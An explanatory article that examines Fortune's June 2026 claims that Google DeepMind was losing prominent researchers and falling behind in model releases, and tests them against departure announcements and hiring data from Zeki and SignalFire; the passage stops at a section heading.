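# Google DeepMind's researcher departures and slower model releases: Fortune's June 2026 report and the evidence for it

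## What Fortune reported, and the background to it

Google DeepMind is the main AI lab of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. On 23 June 2026, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions*, a column for the business magazine Fortune, that well-known researchers were leaving the lab, that its models had dropped in the public rankings, and that it was slow to release new ones. His larger question was whether the lab was falling out of the small group of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

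### The lab and its rivals

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for roughly $500 million, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google's Gemini surges*. The lab became known for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Alba and Love (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, that people inside Google tended to think of DeepMind as a group whose ideas might never reach a Google product.

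Google also had its own AI group, Google Brain, based since 2011 at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce language). In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that one team backed by Google's computing power would move faster. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. In a message to staff published the same day (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis asked for greater speed and simpler decision-making. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would consolidate its teams further.

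By 2025 the lab employed about 6,000 people. Its headquarters and Hassabis stayed in London while its parent company was based in Mountain View, and this arrangement was still causing friction in 2026. In a longer Fortune report from August, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (Nolan, 2026), engineers said that power was moving to California, which Google denied.

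The two rivals in Kahn's column are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety, as Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models* notes. Neither company had listed on a stock exchange as of June 2026, but Kahn expected both to do so within months. That can help them recruit, because employees who join before a listing may get shares that later become very valuable.

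### Behind once before

Google had already scrambled to catch up once, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had been slow to turn it into a product. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that December that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had reassigned teams across the company to build AI products ahead of a conference the following May. Part of the difficulty was commercial, because digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad.

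Google's recovery took three years. Its first Gemini model, released in December 2023, produced historically inaccurate images, and the company admitted that it had "missed the mark". By November 2025, Gemini 3 was scoring so well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding that OpenAI was alarmed. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delaying other projects, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI still had far more users, with 800 million a week for ChatGPT against 650 million a month for Gemini, according to Goldman.

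So the lead that Kahn said Google was losing was about seven months old. Leads in this field can be short, so a lab's position in a particular month may not indicate a lasting decline.

### Models, tiers and releases

Each of the three companies sells its models in tiers, with the number marking the generation and a word marking the tier. A lab's flagship is the most capable model it offers in a generation. In mid-2026 the tiers lined up roughly like this:

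| Company | Flagship tier | Middle tiers | Cheapest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Pro | Flash | Flash-Lite |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Mythos and Fable | Opus, Sonnet | Haiku |
| OpenAI (GPT) | Sol | Terra | Luna |

Google does not always update its model tiers at the same time. In June 2026 its newest Flash model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, while its newest Pro model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the previous generation. The Flash model was also no longer especially cheap. *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a blog post by the developer Simon Willison, gives its price as $1.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $9 per million of output, compared with $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kahn counts both as Google's top models, which seems fair.

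Opus was Anthropic's top tier until the company built a more capable class called Mythos, which it at first judged too dangerous to release. It released a version to the public on 9 June, two weeks before Kahn's column (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the two forms the class now takes. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline certain requests. Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without the classifiers, and only approved customers can use it, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing.

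A flagship is not necessarily the model most customers should choose. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed the newest Fable at twice the price of the newest Opus and recommended starting with Opus for most work.

OpenAI's names in the table come from *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which introduced all three tiers to a limited group of users three days after the column appeared. OpenAI later added a more capable tier, Astra, and its developer guide describes GPT-6.1 Sol as coming close to Astra for less money.

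A model's "release" can refer to either of two stages. It may first come out as a preview, which is open to users but not final, and later reach general availability as a stable, supported version. In its July 2026 list of models for developers, Google calls generally available models "stable" and recommends them for most finished products. Previews may have tighter usage limits, and Google can retire them with as little as two weeks' notice.

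On that list, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a preview five months after it came out, and the newest Pro model without a preview label was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mid-October, Google listed Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of its next generation, as stable, while developers were still using a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone comparing release dates has to decide whether to count a model's preview release or its stable release.

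A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, commonly based on either benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) or people's preferences. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs models through about ten benchmarks and combines the results into a weighted average, its Intelligence Index. On Arena, users pick the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

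A model's leaderboard rank can depend heavily on the type of question. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first in mathematics and 31st in coding on Arena's text leaderboard in late May.

### The three claims

Kahn begins with two departures announced within 48 hours of each other. Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of chatbots, was moving to OpenAI, and Jumper was moving to Anthropic. Others had left earlier to start companies, including David Silver, one of DeepMind's first employees. Kahn presents these departures as part of a stream out of a lab that once boasted that nobody ever left, and links the latest two to a fall of more than 5% in Google's share price the following Monday. The names and destinations are easy to check, but the "stream" is harder to verify because Kahn doesn't say how many people left or how many the lab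 hired.

Kahn writes that Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ranked outside the top five on various leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Kahn does not name the leaderboards or give dates or scores.

Kahn compares Google's pace of releases with Anthropic's. In May, Google promised to make Gemini 3.5 Pro generally available in June. Even if Google met that date, the model would arrive about four months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February. Over the same months, Anthropic released two significant updates to Opus and introduced the Mythos class, which Kahn calls the world leader at long autonomous tasks, particularly in coding and cybersecurity.

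The column compares Google only with Anthropic, so it gives no evidence that Google was slower than OpenAI. It also compares the expected stable release of one Google model with the preview of another. It counts updates to Opus, which was no longer Anthropic's top tier, but not the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it had just named as one of Google's best models. The same issue of the newsletter mentions that nobody could use Fable or Mythos that week, because the US government had placed them under export controls. Kahn may still be right about Google's pace, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on what one counts as a release.

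Kahn uses the three claims to raise a question in a heading, "Is Google DeepMind dropping out of the lead AI pack?", and then attributes the same question to unnamed industry watchers. Kahn never says outright that the lab has dropped out. The column is about the lab's models, not Google's business prospects, which Kahn thinks could hold up well because Google has billions of users and may only need to keep roughly level with its competitors. But Kahn worries that a company content with keeping level will struggle to hold on to the best researchers.

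### What kind of article it is

The piece appeared under Kahn's own name in Eye on AI, a Fortune newsletter. It combines reporting of public events, accounts from unnamed sources, and Kahn's own judgement, which the column usually identifies as such. The sources are current and former employees and others who know the lab. Kahn does not quote them, but reports that they describe a large, bureaucratic organisation that avoids risk. Shazeer and Jumper had not said publicly why they were leaving. Kahn doubts that money was the main reason, in Jumper's case based on several interviews over four years. Kahn's conclusion that Jumper probably saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic is an informed guess by someone who knows him.

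The column includes the argument from Alphabet's defenders that a profitable company with billions of users cannot take the risks a startup can, but it quotes no reply from Google. Nolan's August report is stronger because it quotes three current engineers and a former employee, all anonymous, and includes Google's answers to many of their complaints.

### What evidence would test the claims

Researchers' own announcements can establish who left, when and for which company. Determining whether the lab was losing people faster than it replaced them requires workforce data, ideally the number of people a lab hires for each person who leaves. Announcements aren't enough for this because a Nobel laureate's resignation makes the news, while the hiring of fifty capable engineers does not.

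Checking the rankings requires dated results from named leaderboards, both those based on benchmarks and those based on votes. Checking the pace of releases requires a calendar that separates previews from stable releases and treats each company's smaller models the same way. Insiders' accounts are the main evidence on why people left and why a model was late. Most of those insiders are anonymous, and unhappy people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The fall in the share price is evidence of what investors feared that Monday, if the departures caused it.

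The inference is harder to test, because all three claims could be true even if the departures did no damage. Gemini's rankings had slipped before Shazeer and Jumper announced that they were leaving, so their departures cannot have caused the slip. The slip may instead have contributed to departures, since employees told Nolan that frustration at being behind was one reason people were leaving. Evidence on whether such losses then hold a lab back has to come from studies of research groups that lost their leading members and from what Google released in the months after June.

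## The researchers who left

In June, Kahn named David Silver, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper. By the middle of September about ten more had left, including Google's chief scientist. Fewer than half of them joined OpenAI or Anthropic, the two rivals Kahn was worried about.

### David Silver and earlier founders

Silver left earlier in 2026, after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. Silver's field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* describes Silver as the lead researcher behind AlphaGo and two of its successors, AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and MuZero learned without being given the rules.

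Silver left Google for his own new company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, rather than for OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, investors put $1.1 billion into its seed round, normally a start-up's first and smallest, and valued the company at $5.1 billion. Silver hopes to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, through reinforcement learning rather than large language models.

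Other researchers had made similar moves well before 2026, so DeepMind's old boast that nobody ever left was already out of date. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Antonoglou had worked with Silver on AlphaGo. Nolan also lists two long-serving employees who left, Lasse Espeholt and Wojciech Czarnecki, who is now chief technology officer of a company called Fundamental.

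### Noam Shazeer leaves for the second time

Shazeer joined Google as a software engineer in 2000 and worked on its search engine's spelling correction, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026). In 2017 Shazeer co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, also credits Shazeer with a key role in developing "mixture of experts". This design divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed to run a very large model.

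Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel de Freitas, worked on a Google chatbot called Meena and its successor, LaMDA. Google held back from releasing a chatbot to the public, and the two left in 2021, which Kahn attributes to frustration at the delay. Before leaving, Shazeer may have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, which argued that Google had become too bureaucratic, slow and cautious to beat smaller rivals at AI. Kahn doesn't say who identified Shazeer as the author. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the memo's criticism look prescient.

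Character.AI, the company Shazeer and de Freitas founded, lets people chat with AI characters and soon became one of the most popular chatbot start-ups. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and bring Shazeer back, along with a team of researchers. NDTV estimates that Shazeer owned 30% to 40% of the start-up and made between $750 million and $1 billion from the deal, roughly that share of the $2.7 billion.

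Google made Shazeer a technical lead of Gemini and a vice president of engineering. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) reports that people credit him with a key role in Gemini's progress against ChatGPT. That is plausible, since Gemini 3 came out about a year after his return. But a large team built Gemini, and neither profile identifies his part in any particular model.

In June 2026 Shazeer announced on X that he was joining OpenAI. Altman replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began, adding, "Only took 10 years." Google thanked Shazeer for "meaningful contributions". OpenAI did not say what Shazeer would do there, and it was not clear when he would leave Google.

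News outlets disagree about the date of the announcement. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) gives it as Wednesday 17 June, while Kahn and NDTV Profit say Thursday. NDTV says Wednesday but reproduces the post with a date of 18 June. Time zones are the most likely explanation, because Wednesday evening in California is already Thursday in India. Reuters published its story under a 17 June dateline, so the post must have gone up by then in the United States.

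The $2.7 billion Google paid covered the licence and the other researchers as well as Shazeer, who stayed for less than two years. In that time, Google went from trying to catch up with OpenAI to alarming it.

### John Jumper and the AlphaFold researchers

Jumper announced his departure on X on Friday 19 June, two days after Shazeer. He was a vice president and engineering fellow, and had been at the lab for nearly nine years. He thanked Hassabis in the post for taking "a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his doctorate. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, saving biologists years of laboratory work in some cases. Hassabis replied that AlphaFold had "changed the world", The Indian Express reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

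Jumper planned to take a break before starting at Anthropic and did not say what the new job would be. Kahn expected it to involve biology, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said the company wanted to do more in that field.

By then, however, Jumper was no longer working mainly on proteins. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Mint, Google had moved him to a team developing AI coding tools, where it was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. So the immediate loss was to Google's coding effort, not AlphaFold. Mint gives no details of his work there, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

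Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper from the London office to Anthropic. Nolan reported their moves in August, in a sentence about Mountain View's pull on London staff. The AlphaFold group was breaking up before they left. The Financial Times reported in July that over the previous year DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, the version that made the system famous. Some moved to Gemini projects, and others to work on enzymes, genomics or nuclear fusion.

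Arthur Conmy also moved from DeepMind to Anthropic. Conmy worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, also resigned in June, over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Turner explained the decision in a public post. No one has reported that a rival's offer was involved.

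### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis responded in the week after Jumper's announcement, in an on-stage interview with Semafor at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival in France. He said that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab and that "we win our fair share of the top talent". He called the job market the most "ferociously competitive" the technology industry had ever seen, with people moving between all the leading labs. A Google spokesperson said that a small number of departures would not change the company's course.

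The claim about the bench is believable, given the lab's size. But it doesn't really answer Kahn, who was worried about losing a few exceptional people rather than running short of staff, since even the largest research team in the industry can lose the people who decide what it works on.

"Fair share" is vaguer, because Hassabis gave no figure for it. The claim could still prove wrong, for instance if the lab's share of new hires fell sharply while its rivals' shares grew. Hassabis was also speaking as the head of a company whose investors had just become alarmed, so he was unlikely to say anything more pessimistic.

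The spokesperson's "small number" soon went out of date. About six weeks after the interview, Google's chief scientist left.

### Jeff Dean and Discovery Loop

In a message to staff on Wednesday 5 August, Pichai wrote that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of the lab to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He also wrote that Jeff Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat. Google published this message and one from Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

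Neither message mentioned that Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le were leaving too. Their departures became public the same day, when the new company, Discovery Loop, listed all four founders on its website and Vinyals posted a farewell on X. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) named all four. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (2026) drew attention to the two Pichai had left out.

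Dean joined Google in 1999, when it had 20 employees, as GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend* recounts. Dean and Ghemawat wrote much of the software that let Google run on huge numbers of ordinary computers. Their best-known system, MapReduce, splits a large calculation into pieces, sends them to thousands of machines and combines the results. The two were the only people to become Google Senior Fellows, the company's highest technical rank, according to Financial Express' *DeepMind leads Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat powered Google*.

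Ghemawat belonged to Google's Systems Infrastructure Group, not DeepMind, so only three of the four left the lab. Headlines tended to group all four together.

Dean had recruited Vinyals, a vice president of research at DeepMind, to Google 13 years earlier after a short exchange of emails. Vinyals worked on sequence-to-sequence learning, a method of turning one string of words into another, which researchers used for machine translation. He also worked on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. He later co-led AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, and then Gemini. Le helped found Google Brain and spent years trying to automate the design of AI models. The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026) describes one of his projects, AutoML-Zero, which used machine learning to build other machine-learning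 programs.

With the August departures, Google had lost three technical leaders of Gemini, its most important AI project, in seven weeks. Dean's LinkedIn page gave his role as "Gemini overall co-technical lead", Vinyals used the title "Gemini co-lead" on X, and Shazeer had also been a co-lead. Their departures support Kahn's worry better than the loss of a Nobel laureate who had already done his prize-winning work.

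It is less clear how much those three were still running. Hassabis told staff that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Kavukcuoglu may already have taken over many of the daily decisions. But Hassabis had an obvious reason to reassure people that afternoon, and he didn't say which decisions he meant.

Discovery Loop's founders want to automate scientific research. Their system is supposed to propose an experiment, run it, study the results and try again, with thousands of these loops going at once. They plan to start with machine learning and build any improvements into their own system before moving on to fields such as medicine. Vinyals acknowledged that current models are not especially good at coming up with new ideas to try.

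The company had no staff and no office when it launched. Steven Levy, who interviewed the founders for Wired, reported that they had come up with the idea only weeks earlier. Two venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, led its seed round. Alphabet invested too, although nobody has disclosed how much. Google will supply the computing power for the first year and wants to work with the founders on designing machine-learning systems.

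Google owns part of Discovery Loop and may benefit from what the founders discover, so it is better off than it was when Shazeer left to work for a competitor. But it can no longer assign the founders to Gemini, and Discovery Loop could itself become a competitor if it succeeds in automating AI research.

### The autumn departures

Two more safety researchers announced in September that they had left. Josh Engels had worked on DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wrote on X on 12 September that he had left three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment, announced his resignation two days later. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reported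 that Chughtai would try to get more people working on preventing an AI catastrophe.

Both said that AI was becoming more capable faster than researchers were learning to make it safe. They were criticizing the whole industry and, if anything, thought all the labs were moving too fast, so it would be a mistake to count them as people who left because Google had fallen behind.

At the end of November, the best-known departures were still those of the summer. The Financial Times interviewed Kavukcuoglu about the lab's recovery. Morris's Arabic version of the interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, names Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals among the veterans who had left. Kavukcuoglu said such moves were very common in AI, that the lab's work had not suffered, and that the lab was still attracting impressive people from outside.

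### People who joined

Kavukcuoglu could point to Barret Zoph as one prominent example. On 26 August, three weeks after Dean's exit, Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research. He had held the same title at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He returned to OpenAI in early 2026 to run sales to businesses. The issue of Eye on AI that carried Kahn's column also had a short item on his second departure from OpenAI.

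Like Shazeer in 2024, Zoph was returning to Google. He had spent six years as a research scientist at Google Brain, according to CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*.

Google has also brought in groups through licensing deals like the one with Character.AI. In July 2025 it paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers joined DeepMind as part of the deal.

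These arrivals don't cancel out the losses. Zoph has a strong research record, but Google hired one senior person from OpenAI's circle in the same month that it lost four of its best-known engineers and scientists. However, well-known hires may matter less than they seem to. Semafor's article on the Cannes interview argued that the most important contest between labs is over promising PhD students.

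### What the names leave out

Thirteen of the people named above left Google in 2026, not counting two whose exits Nolan does not date. Four went to Anthropic, one went to OpenAI, and five founded companies. The other three were safety researchers, and none is known to have joined a competing lab. Kahn was right that prominent researchers were leaving, and more left after the column appeared, but fewer than half of these cases fit the picture of talent flowing from DeepMind to its two main rivals.

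Thirteen people out of thousands is a tiny fraction, and the list is certainly incomplete. Nolan's report of 27 August gives some idea of how much it misses. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers' careers, found that 13 of the 29 authors it counted on the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind. Coverage of the AlphaFold exits that summer concentrated on Jumper, Adler and Pritzel. Even a nearly complete list for 2026 would not show whether people were leaving faster than before without a similar list for earlier years.

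The names also don't show why people left. Turner, Engels and Chughtai gave their reasons in public, but people who do that may have unusually strong feelings about their employer or their field. Jumper wrote warmly about DeepMind in the same post that announced his move to a competitor. Journalists can guess, as Kahn did, at the motives of someone who leaves politely, but the announcement is weak evidence either way.

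The list also can't show whether the lab was shrinking. In August, Zeki found that DeepMind was still hiring more researchers and advanced engineers than it was losing.

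## What hiring and departure data show

Zeki Data has come closest to counting everyone who joined and left Google DeepMind, including engineers whose resignations no newspaper covers. The company shared its analysis exclusively with Fortune, and Nolan reported the results on 27 August 2026, three weeks after Jeff Dean's exit became public. Tom Hurd, a former head of homeland security for the British government, founded the company with Margaux Bergen in 2021. In 2024, under the name Zeki Research, it offered governments and companies advice on where talented people go and how to keep them. Dramatic findings are good for that business, which is a reason to check what the numbers can support.

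### Who is in the count

Zeki followed 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a catch-all title at some AI labs. It left out managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff. Nolan warns that the count may be too low, because not everyone's job is public.

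Zeki's figures exclude managers and executives. John Jumper, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals were vice presidents and Dean was chief scientist, so the figures may include none of the four, depending on how Zeki classified them. The figures mostly cover people who worked under leaders like these.

Public profiles can also be out of date. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months while paying their normal salaries. These researchers may not update their profiles until they start their new jobs. Some of the moves that Zeki recorded in the year to August 2026 could therefore reflect decisions made in 2025, when Gemini was still gaining on ChatGPT.

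### From 12 to 1 down to 2 to 1

Zeki's most striking result is that Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan compares the later ratio with 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta, but those ratios are for 2025, while DeepMind's is for a single quarter that had at least a month left when Zeki compiled its data.

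A ratio like this is higher at a lab that is growing quickly, even if its staff are just as likely to leave as anyone else's. Suppose that a fraction *d* of a lab's researchers leave in a year, while its headcount grows by a fraction *g*. The lab has to hire enough people to replace the leavers (*d*) and enough to grow (*g*), so:

ratio = (*d* + *g*) / *d* = 1 + *g*/*d*

If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, the one that grows by 20% hires 3 people for each person who leaves, and the one that grows by 150% hires 16.

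Zeki found that research and engineering headcount had grown by roughly 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind.

For departures, the best lab-by-lab comparison is older. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, measured how many employees were still at each lab two years after joining. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Spread evenly over the two years, DeepMind's 78% means that about 12% of its new staff left each year. Putting these departure rates and Zeki's growth rates into the formula gives the following:

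| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year | Growth per year | Ratio from the formula | Ratio Zeki found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 152% | 15 to 1 | 22 to 1 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 97% | 6 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 27% | 3 to 1 | about 2 to 1 (third quarter of 2026) |

This calculation is rough because it combines data from two firms, covering different years and different groups of staff, but it puts the labs in the right order. DeepMind kept its new staff almost as well as Anthropic did, so nearly all of the gap between 3 to 1 and 15 to 1 comes from Anthropic's faster growth. OpenAI lost new staff faster than DeepMind did, yet its ratio is about twice DeepMind's.

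Anthropic's ratio of 22 to 1 is higher than the formula gives, perhaps because most people at a lab that more than doubles in a year are new and have had little time to leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes a similar point about start-ups, whose small headcounts and short histories make retention hard to assess.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) also compared the number of engineers each company hired with the number who left, and its ratios were much lower than Zeki's. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports them as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for the whole of Google. SignalFire and Zeki count different jobs, which may explain part of the gap. But if 11% of Anthropic's staff were leaving each year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean the company was growing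 by only 18% a year. That is hard to believe of Anthropic in 2025, so Zeki's figure is probably closer to the truth.

### Were more people leaving, or fewer arriving?

DeepMind's ratio could have fallen because more people left, the lab hired fewer, or both. The figures Zeki shared do not show which.

Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on them. A month earlier, though, it had told Axios for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) that attrition among its "AI talent" was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. Google did not give the attrition rates, and "AI talent" may include many people outside DeepMind. The attrition comparison also covers a period that ended before the August departures.

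The acceptance rate is less impressive than it sounds, because SignalFire puts Anthropic's at 95% and any company can raise its rate by making formal offers only to candidates who are likely to accept. Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2025 that Google's figures for retention and new hires were both "healthy", according to Business Today (2025), but he didn't publish those figures either.

Still, Google and Zeki could both be right. If 10% of researchers left each year, the ratio of hires to departures would drop from 4:1 to 2:1 if the lab's annual growth slowed from 30% to 10%. Slower hiring would also fit the wider market. SignalFire (2026) found that hiring at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, was 25% below its 2019 level, although engineering hiring was down only 11%.

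The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also be too high. Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of the quarter that Zeki uses for comparison. If Brain researchers then changed their employer on LinkedIn to Google DeepMind, a count of public profiles could have treated them as new arrivals. With 10% of staff leaving each year, a ratio of 12 to 1 means a lab is growing by 110% a year, which is much more like a merger than ordinary recruitment. Zeki may have corrected for this, but Nolan's article doesn't mention a correction. The ratio probably did fall, though perhaps from a lower peak, since DeepMind's rivals were hiring far more aggressively by 2026.

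### Europe

The regional figures are harder for Google to dismiss. Hurd told Nolan that DeepMind had long led in Europe. In 2022–23, it made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, the sharpest drop Zeki recorded for a major lab in any region.

Whether DeepMind hired fewer people in Europe depends on how much total hiring there grew. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022, or about 1.9 times over three years. If Europe grew at that pace, DeepMind hired about 35 people there in 2025–26 for every 49 it hired in 2022–23, a drop of nearly 30%. The drop would be smaller if Europe grew faster than the sector average, as it may have done once American labs started recruiting there in earnest. If hiring there grew 2.6 times, DeepMind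 could have hired as many people as before and still ended up with an 18.6% share.

Which companies gained is not entirely clear. Hurd pointed first to the superintelligence teams at Microsoft and Meta, with OpenAI and Anthropic "on the side". Elsewhere, Nolan's article names Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI as the main beneficiaries. Either way, researchers in London or Paris had many more places to work than in 2022, so some decline from 49% was almost inevitable.

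DeepMind opened a research lab in Singapore in November 2025, but it also faces new competition in Asia from ByteDance of China, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India, which have been gaining share there.

### Where the leavers went

In June, Kahn described the "woosh of talent" leaving DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left in the 12 months to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 39%. The proportion was almost the same among the thirteen well-known people who left in 2026, five of whom joined one of those two companies.

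Another 21% went to Meta, which hired none of the thirteen. Reporters covering the famous names would have missed almost all of this movement, even though Meta hired more of DeepMind's researchers and engineers than OpenAI did. The remaining 40% went elsewhere.

In 2025, SignalFire found that for every engineer who moved from Anthropic to DeepMind, nearly 11 went the other way. The equivalent figure for OpenAI was eight. A year later, The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* repeated the 11-to-1 figure in its coverage of the June departures without saying it was from 2025, so readers could easily have taken it for a new finding. SignalFire's June 2026 report has no updated figures for moves between the labs or for their retention rates.

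Part of the imbalance comes from the labs' difference in size. If one lab has five times as many engineers as another, and each loses the same percentage to the other, five people will move to the smaller lab for every one who moves to the larger. SignalFire acknowledges this, describing DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team as "ripe for movement". A young company that is doubling in size also has many more jobs to offer. But size and growth alone seem unlikely to explain a ratio of 11 to 1, and Anthropic was probably the more attractive employer for many of these engineers.

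SignalFire published that figure in May 2025, six months before Google released Gemini 3. Losing many engineers to Anthropic evidently didn't stop Google from catching up that year, although those engineers may have been less important than the ones who left in 2026.

### The "net loss" in language models

Zeki also compared the expertise of people who joined and left DeepMind over the past 12 months. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound, made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. Nolan reports this as a net loss in those fields, which would be serious because these specialists build Gemini.

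But these are percentages of groups of different sizes. If two people join for every one who leaves, 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 hires would include about 31, so the lab would have about 12 more of them.

The example is only illustrative, because the 2-to-1 ratio is for one quarter and the percentages cover a year. But the number of specialists would fall only if DeepMind hired fewer than about 1.23 people for each one who left. The ratio is unlikely to have been that low over the whole year, because it had been coming down from a much higher level.

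The specialists' share of the staff probably did fall. In the example, the lab grows by 100 people, only 12 of whom work on language models. If such specialists made up more than 12% of the lab before, their share would shrink. That would be odd for a company trying to catch up in language models, and it suggests that DeepMind was finding these people harder to recruit or keep than others. The count also gives equal weight to a new PhD graduate and a veteran of several Gemini models, so the lab could have gained specialists while losing experience.

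Zeki found that DeepMind had also lost ground in computer vision but was gaining in robotics and in machine learning for science, which includes AlphaFold.

### The AlphaFold2 authors

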